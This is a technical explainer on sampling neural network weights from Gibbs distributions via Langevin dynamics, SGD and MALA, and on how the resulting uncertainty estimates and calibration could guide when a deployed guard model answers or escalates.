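# Gibbs distributions over network weights as uncertainty estimates for deployed models

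## From noisy training to a distribution over weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data, and companies normally deploy that setting. Many other settings would have fitted the data about as well, and they can give different answers on an unfamiliar input. A Gibbs distribution over weights covers all the settings and puts more probability on those that fit better. Engineers can draw several networks from it, give them the same query, and treat disagreement among their answers as a measure of what the training data left undetermined. If the measure is reliable, engineers could use it to decide when a deployed model should answer on its own and when it should abstain or escalate (pass the query to a human, a stronger model or a further check).

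### Why one network's confidence can mislead

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. The question may come from a careful parent or from someone planning self-harm. Before the chatbot answers, the message goes through a guard model: a language model whose only job is to label messages as safe or unsafe. The guard computes one score for the word "unsafe" and one for "safe", z₁ and z₂, and converts the pair into a probability:

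p(unsafe) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

If the operator lets the message through because the result is 0.03, and the label is wrong, probably nobody will notice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) argues more generally that in safety-critical systems a confident error tends to go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in.

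The procedure doesn't guarantee that about 3 in 100 messages with this score are unsafe. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training examples, but how the score behaves on new messages has to be measured. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error, or ECE) was 14.4% for the best guard on user prompts and 11.4% for the best on chatbot responses.

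Newer guards are also poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B, one of the strongest classifiers in their comparison, and 8.75% for a guard of their own design. They also attached each of 250 harmless responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard labelled the responses unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. Some of the misplaced confidence may therefore come from relying on cues in the prompt rather than on the response being judged.

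Asking a model to state its confidence does not get around the problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. For the 87 that passed an audit, its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, but it resolved only nine (0.103). The stated probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen success had a higher one than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. The list excluded problems the model rated below 50%, so the study does not test its lower estimates.

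Models vary in whether they are overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, so an operator can't correct for this by applying a single discount. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overconfidence on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations, but underconfidence on two question sets where the models did very well. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) infers each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often the model chooses to escalate. Four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, overestimated their accuracy in 75 to 92% of the conditions, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B underestimated theirs in most.

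A single score also doesn't show whether the network lacked relevant training data. The guard could give a message a score of 0.03 whether its training data included thousands of similar messages or none. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the guard's score with the scores of other networks that fit the training data equally well.

### The Gibbs distribution, the prior and the posterior

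Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the total training loss: a number for each training example that grows with the network's error on it, added up over all examples. For a classifier this number is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Add a penalty R(w) on the weights, most often a constant times the sum of their squares, and call the total U(w). The Gibbs distribution is then

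p(w) = exp(−U(w)/T) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and T is the temperature. The formula comes from physics, with U in the role of energy; Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, call it the Boltzmann distribution.

Temperature sets how widely the distribution spreads around low-loss weights. If two settings of the weights differ in U by 1, the one with lower U is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at T = 1, about 22,000 times as probable at T = 0.1, and only 1.1 times as probable at T = 10. L is the total loss over the training examples, but much training code uses the average. With 40,000 examples, averaging divides the loss term by 40,000, which has the same effect on that term as multiplying the temperature by 40,000.

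Without the penalty, there may be no distribution at all. For example, a toy network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, and the loss (uv − 1)²/2 fits perfectly whenever uv = 1. The weights can be u = 1, v = 1 or u = 100, v = 0.01, and there is no limit to how large one of them can get. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) plots the distribution for this network at T = 0.15. As the penalty shrinks, the probability spreads out along the curve of perfect fits towards infinity. With no penalty, Z is infinite and the formula no longer defines probabilities.

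The penalty can also be interpreted as a prior belief about the weights. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the distribution over weights assumed before seeing any data, and the likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the data, is proportional to the product of the two. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If L is the negative log-likelihood and R is the negative log-prior, then exp(−U) is the posterior up to a constant, so the Gibbs distribution at T = 1 is the Bayesian posterior. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

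Both conditions matter, and they are easy to violate with squared-error loss. Helias and colleagues work through the case where L is half the sum of squared errors and the penalty is γ/2 times the sum of squared weights. In the notation used here, the Gibbs distribution is then the posterior for a model whose labels have Gaussian noise of variance T and whose weights have a Gaussian prior of variance T/γ. So the temperature has to equal the actual variance of the label noise. (Dividing U by that variance beforehand brings the correct temperature back to 1.) Halving T without changing γ also halves the variance of the prior, which the engineer may not have intended. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) similarly finds, for another class of networks, that the label noise determines the temperature and the penalty must match the prior.

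For a guard model, nobody knows the right prior, and the noise includes disagreement among human annotators about what counts as unsafe. The posterior follows correctly from the stated assumptions, but it can still be wrong about painkillers.

### Why noise leaves a spread of weights

Langevin dynamics is a way of drawing networks from the Gibbs distribution by training them noisily. One step reads

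w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here ∇U(w) is the gradient, the direction in which U rises fastest; η is a small step size; and ξ is a fresh random number for each weight, drawn from the standard normal distribution. Without the last term, the update is ordinary gradient descent.

Gradient descent stops at a minimum of the loss because the gradient there is zero. With noise, the weights keep getting pushed away from the minimum, and the gradient pulls them back harder the further they move. After a long time these two effects balance. The weights still move, but the fraction of time they spend in each region converges to the probability that the Gibbs distribution assigns to it.

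If U rises as kw²/2 along one weight w, the long-run variance of that weight is T/k, provided the steps are small. At T = 1, a steep direction with k = 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a shallow one with k = 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 10. The training data (or the penalty) constrain the weights tightly in steep directions. In shallow directions the constraint is weak, so the samples range widely, and predictions that depend on those weights vary from one sampled network to the next. This is why one can hope that the spread shows which predictions the training data leave uncertain.

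*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses this correspondence to interpret its theory both as Bayesian inference and as the end state of noisy training. The noise can be small, but it must be present throughout training. Without noise, training can stop at a point that depends on the initial weights, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that this point may differ from the result of letting the distribution settle first and then lowering the temperature towards zero.

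In practice, engineers compute each gradient from a small batch of the data, because using the full training set at every step would take too much computation. The resulting method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is approximate because the step size is finite and the choice of batch adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) calls samplers of this family fundamentally biased, both because of the batch noise and because they omit the accept-or-reject step that more computationally intensive samplers use to correct their errors.

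### The model average and two kinds of uncertainty

Once a sampler has produced M networks, the simplest thing to do is to average their predictions. The model average for a query x is

p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

which approximates an integral over the whole distribution of weights. The samples may come from several separate runs or, as Helias and colleagues suggest, from one run stopped at different times after it has reached equilibrium.

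The average alone hides how much the networks' predictions differ. If five of ten sampled guards give a probability of 0.99 that the painkiller question is unsafe and the other five give 0.01, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had given 0.5. But in the first case the predictions are confident and conflicting, while in the second every network gives even odds.

Entropy separates the two. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the entropy in nats is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.69 when p = 0.5. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ten networks' average prediction. Subtracting the mean of the networks' own entropies gives the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which sampled network is right. Mutual information is the usual measure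 of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove.

| Ten sampled networks | Model average | Total uncertainty (nats) | Mean entropy of each network (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five give 0.99, five give 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All ten give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

(The first row seems to be off by 0.01 only because of rounding.)

The two rows call for different remedies. Labelling more messages like this one should settle the first case. More labels of the same kind won't help in the second, perhaps because annotators split evenly on such questions. An operator who escalated only on high mutual information would leave the second case to the guard, whose prediction there is effectively a coin flip, so total uncertainty is still needed. Neither measure catches a third case, in which all ten networks give 0.01 and all ten are wrong.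 Total uncertainty is then low and mutual information is zero. This can happen when networks share an architecture and a training set.

Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variability can fall on either side, depending on the type of model and its inputs. A guard that sees only the painkiller question may stay at 0.5 however much data it has. If it also sees the preceding conversation, more data might resolve the same uncertainty.

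### Deep ensembles and LoRA

Running a sampler until it settles takes a lot of computation. The usual alternative, a deep ensemble, is simpler. Engineers train several networks separately from different random starting weights, with no added noise, and average their predictions. Izmailov and colleagues point out that such an ensemble represents only the peaks of the posterior, without the spread around each peak. It is the natural baseline for any Gibbs sampler, since a sampler that cannot beat it has little to offer in practice. Even a few full copies of a large language model are a burden, and Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, name the resources needed to train and run them as a serious obstacle.

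Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces that burden. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to chosen weight matrices, written as the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, that means about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Lek and colleagues built their guard this way. Sampling only B and A is practical, but the resulting spread leaves out uncertainty about the billions of fixed weights. The product form also has the same problem as the toy network, because doubling B and halving A doesn't change the output. The distribution therefore needs a penalty here too, to keep it from spreading without limit.

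### Four questions for the evidence

The deployment rule that these uncertainty estimates are meant to support can be simple. *UniGuard* (2026) tests one in which a guard decides by itself when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise defers to a human or a stronger model. Replacing the single network's confidence with a sampled uncertainty estimate makes sense only if four questions all have good answers.

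The sampler may not reach the Gibbs distribution in practice, because the mathematics applies to very long runs with very small steps, and a real training budget allows neither.

Even perfect samples from the distribution over weights may give probabilities that don't match observed frequencies, because the distribution depends on the chosen prior, likelihood and temperature. If the probabilities do match, about nine in ten of the messages to which the model average gives a 0.9 probability of being unsafe should be unsafe. Checking this requires a comparison with real labels.

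The match may not hold on deployed queries. Helias and colleagues assume, as is usual in the theory, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Users who rewrite a request to get past a guard break that assumption on purpose. When Liu and colleagues tested ordinary single guards on such attacks, one of them, WildGuard, still classified the prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

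The uncertainty estimate must also separate queries well enough to set a threshold. An estimate can be calibrated on average and still give most queries intermediate values, in which case nearly everything goes to the human. *UniGuard* reports a similar problem with a poorly calibrated guard, which scored well on the cases it accepted but accepted only a small set of easy ones and would have deferred the majority.

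## What theory says about where noisy training settles

A short calculation proves that the Gibbs distribution is the stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics when steps are infinitely small and gradients are exact. Real training uses finite steps and approximate gradients, and the harder results concern how far from the Gibbs distribution the weights end up and how long they take to get near it.

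### Why the Gibbs distribution stays unchanged

Picture a huge number of copies of one network, all training at once with independent noise. Let p(w, t) be the density of copies near weights w at time t. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how this density changes. For a single weight it reads

∂p/∂t = −∂J/∂w, with J = −U′(w) p − T ∂p/∂w

J is the current, the net rate at which copies pass the point w from left to right. Its first term comes from the gradient, which moves every copy downhill at speed U′. The second comes from the noise, which moves copies left and right equally often. If more copies sit to the left of w than to the right, more of them cross rightwards, so the net flow runs from crowded regions to sparse ones. (The noise in one step has variance 2ηT, and the coefficient T is half the variance per unit of time.) The equation itself only records that the density at a point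 falls when more copies leave than arrive.

For the Gibbs distribution, p = exp(−U/T)/Z, the chain rule gives ∂p/∂w = −(U′/T) p. The noise term −T ∂p/∂w therefore equals +U′p, which cancels the gradient term. The current is zero at every w, so the density doesn't change. With many weights, the gradient ∇U replaces U′ and the same cancellation happens in every direction. The cancellation requires the noise to have the same strength T in all directions and at all settings of the weights.

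Copies that already follow the Gibbs distribution will therefore keep following it. Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling* that, under mild conditions, copies that start from a different distribution converge to the Gibbs distribution, which is the only stationary one. Those conditions don't limit how long convergence takes.

### Finite steps and small batches

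One weight is enough to see what real training changes. Let U = aw²/2, so that a is the curvature, and let each batch gradient equal the true gradient plus an error of variance s². A step of size h is then

w ← w − h(aw + sζ) + √(2hT) ξ

where ζ and ξ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. If the weight has variance V before the step, it has variance (1 − ha)²V + h²s² + 2hT afterwards. In the long run the two must be equal, and solving for V gives

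V = (2T + hs²) / (a(2 − ha))

The Gibbs distribution has variance T/a. With a = T = 1 the correct answer is 1. At h = 0.1 the formula gives 1.05 with exact gradients and 1.58 with s² = 10. Small batches do most of the damage here, and their effect is like raising the temperature from T to T + hs²/2, in this case from 1 to 1.5. (Once ha reaches 2, each step overshoots so badly that the weight has no stationary distribution at all.)

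This is the bias of SGLD, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Reducing the step size h reduces the bias, because at each step the added noise contributes 2hT to the variance and the batch error contributes h²s², which shrinks faster as h decreases. At h = 0.001, the variance in the example is 1.01. For exact gradients, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the distribution averaged over the whole run converges to the right one if the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

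With smaller steps, though, the influence of the starting value takes more steps to fade. Each step multiplies that influence by 1 − ha, so it fades in roughly 1/(ha) steps. For a = 1, that is about 10 steps at h = 0.1 and 1,000 at h = 0.001.

With a real training set the trade-off is much worse. U adds up the loss over n examples, so SGLD multiplies the average gradient of a batch of b examples by n, which also multiplies its error by n. If the gradient of a single example has variance v, then s² = n²v/b, while the curvature grows only in proportion to n. Suppose v equals the average curvature per example, as it does near the true weights when the likelihood is correct. Keeping the batch contribution to 1% of T = 1 then requires a step so small that the effect of the starting value takes about 50 passes through the training set to fade. All directions share that step, so a direction with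 a thousandth of the curvature needs about 50,000 passes. Most of the uncertainty should be in these shallow directions.

### What plain SGD samples from

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small batches and no added noise. Its weights still fluctuate, so they might serve as samples while requiring less computation than SGLD. In the one-weight example, setting T = 0 leaves a variance of about hs²/(2a) for small steps, which is what Langevin dynamics would give at temperature hs²/2. With s² = 10, a step size of 0.2 corresponds to a temperature of 1.

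Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) interpret SGD as approximate Bayesian inference on this basis. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) state that this interpretation requires Gaussian gradient noise with the same variance in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and a loss with no flat directions at its minimum. They add that neural networks violate these conditions because the noise varies with direction and position, and the loss has many flat directions.

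Sampling relies on the weights spreading further in shallow directions than in steep ones, and unequal noise can prevent this. If the variance of the batch noise is proportional to the curvature, the a in hs²/(2a) cancels, and SGD gives every direction the same variance. Huang and Deng (2026) report in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that SGD noise tends to be strongest in the steepest directions, though they warn that the approximation behind this claim can be poor. Corlouer and colleagues cite a result for two-layer linear networks in which the weights fluctuate less in the flatter directions, the reverse of what sampling needs.

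The noise can also disappear. Corlouer and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between, and assume that the layers are balanced and aligned. The stationary distribution of each component that the network learns is a single point when the labels contain no noise, and approximately a Gibbs distribution when they do. Other networks can settle at a single point for the same reason. If a network fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. This happens whether it has fitted a hundred examples or a million, so the spread of the weights can't show how much data was missing.

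In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) write the stationary density of SGD as exp(−Φ/τ), where τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They prove that Φ is the training loss only if the noise has equal strength in all directions. Otherwise SGD settles around the minima of a different function, and the part of the gradient that Φ can't account for pushes the weights around closed loops of constant density. The current J, which was zero for the Gibbs distribution, is then nonzero, but it circulates, with as much entering each region as leaving it.

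The proof of the loops assumes that this leftover force has zero divergence, which Chaudhari and Soatto take from thermodynamics. Their premise about noise has direct support, since the batch noise in small image classifiers occupied only 0.3 to 2% of the available dimensions. The evidence for circulation is less direct. They trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data, recorded the weights after each pass, and found slow oscillations and correlations over very long gaps. A weight that drifts slowly along a shallow direction would also show long correlations, so the correlations alone don't prove that the weights circulate.

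For a few simple models, the stationary distribution has an exact formula. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) starts from networks like the two-weight one described earlier, written here as f(x) = uwx. Gradient descent without noise keeps u² − w² constant. Adding equal Gaussian noise to both weights, with no penalty, makes them wander without limit. Under SGD, u² − w² decays to zero, so the weights settle where |u| = |w|.

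That preference is harmless by itself, because predictions depend only on the product uw. But the predictions don't follow a Gibbs distribution either. In the simplest case, a regression with one weight v and loss (vx − y)², the stationary distribution is

p(v) ∝ C(v)^(−1 − m/(2rq)) × g(v)

C(v) is the variance of the gradient at v, which grows like v² far from the minimum; m is the mean of x² plus the strength of any penalty; q is the variance of x²; r is the learning rate divided by the batch size; and g stays within fixed bounds. The Gibbs distribution for this loss would be a bell curve, but the distribution that training settles into has tails that fall off much more slowly, as a power of v. If x follows a standard normal distribution and there is no penalty, then m = 1 and q = 2, and the expected error becomes infinite when r reaches 0.5.

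Ziyin and colleagues extend the exact solution to diagonal linear networks of any depth and width. These networks are sums of products of single weights, so they can represent only linear functions. Even so, their stationary distributions change behaviour abruptly as the noise level varies, and SGD visits some solutions more often than others with the same training loss.

### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

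Some researchers think that batch noise follows a heavy-tailed (Lévy) distribution rather than a Gaussian. In such a distribution, enormous errors are rare but still common enough to make the variance infinite. If s² is infinite, the one-weight formula gives an infinite variance for the weight as well. Huang and Deng explain that under such noise the weights would occasionally make very long jumps, and the time to leave a low-loss region would depend mainly on the region's width rather than its depth.

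Sceptics offer other explanations for the same observations. Noise that is Gaussian at each setting of the weights, but larger at some settings than at others, looks heavy-tailed when pooled over a run. In the regression of Ziyin and colleagues, Gaussian noise of varying size is enough to produce power-law tails. According to work that Huang and Deng cite, the heavy tails in language models may come from the text itself, where a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Other researchers have re-examined the original evidence for Lévy noise.

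In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found signs of heavy tails in LoRA fine-tuning, and errors that grew with distance from the final weights. These results are compatible with either side of the dispute, which remains open, but both accounts contradict the assumption of constant Gaussian noise that the Bayesian reading of SGD needs.

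The usual remedy for huge gradients is to clip them to a maximum length. Sahin and colleagues point out that in a sampler, clipping the gradient without changing the added noise can change the stationary distribution. They instead compute four gradient estimates, take a kind of median of three, and clip only the difference between the fourth and that median.

### Low-loss regions that are far apart

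Even with exact gradients and tiny steps, Langevin dynamics can take extremely long to sample different regions of weights in the right proportions. Suppose the guard model has two regions of good weights, equally probable under the Gibbs distribution. Networks from one region assign the painkiller question a 0.99 probability of being unsafe, and networks from the other assign it 0.01. The correct model average is 0.5. A run that never leaves the first region yields an average of 0.99 and shows no disagreement between networks. If three-quarters of the runs start in the first region, the rest start in the second, and none cross, the average over all runs is 0.745.

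To move between regions, the weights have to cross any higher-loss barrier that separates them. For noise of equal and constant strength, Huang and Deng give the standard result that the waiting time grows like exp(ΔU/T), where ΔU is the height of the barrier. Because U is a total over the training set, a barrier that raises the average loss by just 0.0005 has a height of 20 when there are 40,000 examples. At T = 1, exp(ΔU/T) is then about 485 million. *Fast Conditional Mixing of MCMC Algorithms for Non-log-concave Distributions* (2023) describes the same problem for a mixture of two bell curves, where the rate at which Langevin sampling converges falls exponentially with the distance between them.

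Large networks may have fewer barriers between solutions than this picture suggests. Curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, and Huang and Deng cite a proof that, for sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations, all weight settings below any given loss form one connected set. These results are evidence against high barriers, but they don't establish that noisy training crosses between solutions quickly. A path can be long and narrow, and random noise in millions of directions may rarely follow it.

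Since nobody can guarantee fast convergence in general, theorists have looked for a weaker property that they can guarantee. Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed relative Fisher information. For a sampler whose current distribution is μ and whose target is π, it is

FI(μ‖π) = average over μ of ‖∇ log(μ/π)‖²

The Fisher information of μ relative to π compares the slopes of their log-densities, not their heights. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, the target π is an equal mixture of two bell curves of width one, centred at −m and m. The distribution μ mixes the same two curves but gives three-quarters of its probability to the left one and one-quarter to the right. μ is about 1.5 times π near the left peak and 0.5 times π near the right peak. Because the ratio is almost constant around each peak, the slopes of the log-densities almost match there. The ratio changes only in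 the gap between the peaks, where μ has almost no probability. For m = 10 the Fisher information is therefore below 10⁻¹⁹, even though a quarter of the probability is on the wrong side.

A guarantee of small Fisher information can therefore hold even when the proportions between regions are badly wrong. Under Langevin dynamics at T = 1, Fisher information is exactly the speed at which μ approaches π, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). A tiny value means that the sampler has almost stopped making progress, either because μ is already close to π or because the sampler is stuck. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) treats Fisher information as a measure of how stuck a sampler is. The paper also reports a proof that, if each region is easy to sample by itself, small Fisher information means that μ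 is close to a mixture of the correct regional distributions, possibly in the wrong proportions.

The guarantee therefore ensures the right spread around each solution but doesn't ensure that the balance between solutions is right. A deep ensemble has roughly the opposite weakness, because it leaves out that spread. The newest guarantees, from Sahin and colleagues in October 2026, allow for heavy-tailed noise that varies with the weights, but they too are stated in Fisher information and can hold when the balance is wrong.

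### The accept-or-reject correction

There is an exact cure for the error that finite steps cause. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) treats each Langevin step from w to w′ as a proposal. It accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, exp(−[U(w′) − U(w)]/T) × q(w|w′)/q(w′|w)}

where q(w′|w) is the density with which the algorithm proposes w′ from w. After a rejection the weights stay where they are. Multiply this acceptance probability by the Gibbs density at w and by q(w′|w), and the result is the flow from w to w′. It equals the smaller of exp(−U(w)/T) q(w′|w) and exp(−U(w′)/T) q(w|w′), divided by Z, and swapping w and w′ leaves that unchanged. Every flow therefore has an equal flow in the opposite direction, whatever the step size. In the one-weight example with exact gradients, MALA gives a variance of exactly 1 at h = 0.1.

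Adding an accept-or-reject step does not remove the barriers, because each proposal still moves only a short distance. *Fisher information lower bounds for sampling* (Chewi, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with this step, the number of gradient evaluations must grow at least polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, when error is measured in the weaker sense of Fisher information.

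The bigger practical obstacle is that MALA needs the loss on the whole training set for every proposal. Using a batch instead changes the distribution being sampled. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting distribution in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*. Suppose each example enters the batch with probability ρ = 0.1, and the algorithm multiplies the batch loss by ten to compensate. Under the Gibbs distribution, an example that adds c to U/T multiplies the probability of the weights by exp(−c). With batches, the factor becomes ρ exp(−c/ρ) + 1 − ρ, an average over the cases where the example is in the batch and where it isn't. This factor never drops below 0.9, however badly the network gets the example wrong.

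Their correction drops the tenfold scaling and subtracts a constant, log ρ, from the exponent for every example in the batch, which turns exp(−c) into exp(−c)/ρ. The factor is then proportional to exp(−c) + 1 − ρ. For small c this behaves like a Gibbs distribution at 2 − ρ times the intended temperature, so the engineer can compensate by lowering the temperature beforehand. The table shows the factors after that adjustment, relative to an example the network fits perfectly.

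| Contribution c of one example | Full training set | Batches, uncorrected | Batches, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.900 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.900 | 0.474 |

The corrected version is close when each example contributes little, but it doesn't penalize large errors nearly enough. Its main advantage is an error bound, proved by Bieringer and colleagues, that improves with the size of the full training set, whereas the corresponding bound for the uncorrected version improves only with batch size.

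### What the theorem on credible sets covers

Bieringer and colleagues also prove a result about credible balls that holds for ordinary MALA too. A credible ball is the set of functions within some distance of the model average, with that distance chosen so that the ball contains, say, 95% of the posterior. Ideally, the true function would lie in the ball at least 95% of the time. They prove that the ball shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as the data grow, for networks with one hidden layer of suitable width and a sufficiently smooth true function.

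The proof that a ball contains the truth is for a larger ball. Its radius is based on the spread of the sampled weights around a fixed centre, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of examples (about 10.6 for 40,000). The radius depends on spread in the weights rather than disagreement between predictions because very different weights can give the same function, so agreement in predictions puts no limit on the distance between weights. Measuring spread in the weights makes the ball wide, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. The posterior therefore contains many distant copies of every good network, and a ball around one fixed centre has to reach most of them.

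Two further details limit how an operator could use the result. Distance is averaged over inputs from the training distribution, so the true function can lie inside the ball and still be far from the model average on a particular query. The proof also requires a high temperature, and Bieringer and colleagues' explicit setting amounts to assuming label noise with a variance of at least 96, even for a function that stays between −1 and 1.

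For deeper networks, they prove only that the sampled networks approach the true function at nearly the best possible rate. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show that the spread between samples matches the remaining error.

In their experiment, Bieringer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and 10,401 weights on 10,000 points with a gap in the middle of the input range. The samples spread out in the gap, as they should. The average radius of the credible balls was 0.0014 for full MALA and, with one-tenth of the data per step, 0.0135 for the uncorrected batch version and 0.0077 for the corrected one. For all three methods, the balls contained the true function in all ten runs. The nominal level was 99.5%, but ten runs are too few to distinguish that from 90%. The batch chains sometimes got stuck after accepting an unusually easy batch. The researchers restarted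 them when that happened and kept retuning the strength of the correction, so their procedure differs slightly from the one in the theorems.

A related method, *AdamMCMC* from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), puts Adam, a widely used optimiser, inside MALA. According to KIT's summary, it stretches proposals along the direction of Adam's update so that the algorithm accepts more of them at ordinary step sizes. KIT claims that the method converges to the exact Gibbs posterior and takes about 15% more training time than Adam on eight GPUs. An accept-or-reject step can give that exactness only if it uses the full training loss. On batches, it would run into the problem that Bieringer and colleagues identified.

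### Networks of deployed size

The stationarity calculation holds for a network of any size, as long as U is smooth and the penalty keeps Z finite. It doesn't show how long training must run to get close to the stationary distribution, and the theorems that do rely on assumptions that realistic networks don't satisfy.

Balasubramanian and colleagues assume that the curvature of U has a fixed upper limit everywhere. The two-weight network f(x) = uvx, with loss (uv − 1)²/2, violates this assumption because its curvature in the direction of v is 10,000 at u = 100, v = 0.01 and keeps growing with u. Sahin and colleagues let the curvature grow, but at most in proportion to the gradient. This still excludes the two-weight network. With a penalty of 0.005(u² + v²) added to the loss, the gradient doubles from 1 to 2 between u = 100 and u = 200 on the curve of perfect fits, while the curvature quadruples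 from about 10,000 to about 40,000.

Even where the assumptions hold, the number of steps in the theorem of Balasubramanian and colleagues grows with the square of the number of weights. For the rank-8 LoRA correction of a single matrix, with about 66,000 trainable numbers, the square is over 4 billion, before multiplying by the factors for curvature and accuracy. This is an upper bound, so a sampler may need far fewer steps in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

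One line of theory gets easier as networks grow. Huang and Deng review results on very wide two-layer networks whose output is an average over N neurons. Under convexity and regularity conditions, noisy gradient descent brings such a network exponentially fast towards a state in which the neurons are almost independent draws from a single Gibbs distribution. But an average of N independent draws varies only by about 1/√N, so in the wide limit the sampled networks all make the same predictions, and disagreement between them can't be used to estimate uncertainty.

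Sahin and colleagues analyse a step size that depends on smoothness and noise constants, which are hard to determine for a large model. In their experiments with fine-tuned language models, they therefore use AdamW, a variant of Adam, and add Gaussian noise after each update. Their convergence theorems do not cover this procedure.

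## How calibration is defined and measured

Bayesian theory gives conditions under which exact samples from the Gibbs distribution yield probabilities that match observed frequencies. Those conditions are strict, so engineers also have to check the match on labelled data, and every common check can miss some kinds of mismatch.

### What counts as calibrated

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

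P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to the label it picks.

For a guard model it is more useful to look at the probability of "unsafe" directly. If m is the guard's probability that a message is unsafe, then 3% of the messages with m = 0.03 should be unsafe. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use this definition for problems with two labels, and measure departures from it by

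CE = √( average of (m − P(unsafe | m))² )

A guard can be calibrated under one definition but not the other. Suppose that, at confidence 0.9, a guard says "safe" and "unsafe" equally often, and is right 85% of the time when it says "safe" and 95% of the time when it says "unsafe". Overall, these verdicts are right 90% of the time, so the guard looks perfectly calibrated if we consider only its confidence. But 15% of the messages it passes at that confidence are unsafe, when the operator expects 10%.

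### Why the exact posterior is calibrated

The proof needs three assumptions. First, the true weights w*, which give every message its actual probability of being unsafe, are drawn from the prior. Second, the labels in the training data D and the label y of a new message x are drawn from the assumed likelihood with weights w*. Third, the choice of x gives no information about w* beyond what D gives.

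By Bayes' rule, the posterior is then the distribution of w* given D. Writing y = 1 for "unsafe", this gives

P(y = 1 | x, D) = average of p(y = 1 | x, w) over the posterior = m

where m is the model average with unlimited samples. Now collect all the cases in which m equals some number q. In each of them the message is unsafe with probability q, so the same holds for the whole collection:

P(y = 1 | m = q) = q

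*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes the calibration of intervals with a simulation. One draws a true value from the prior, generates data from it, and computes a 95% posterior interval. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals contain the true value that generated their data.

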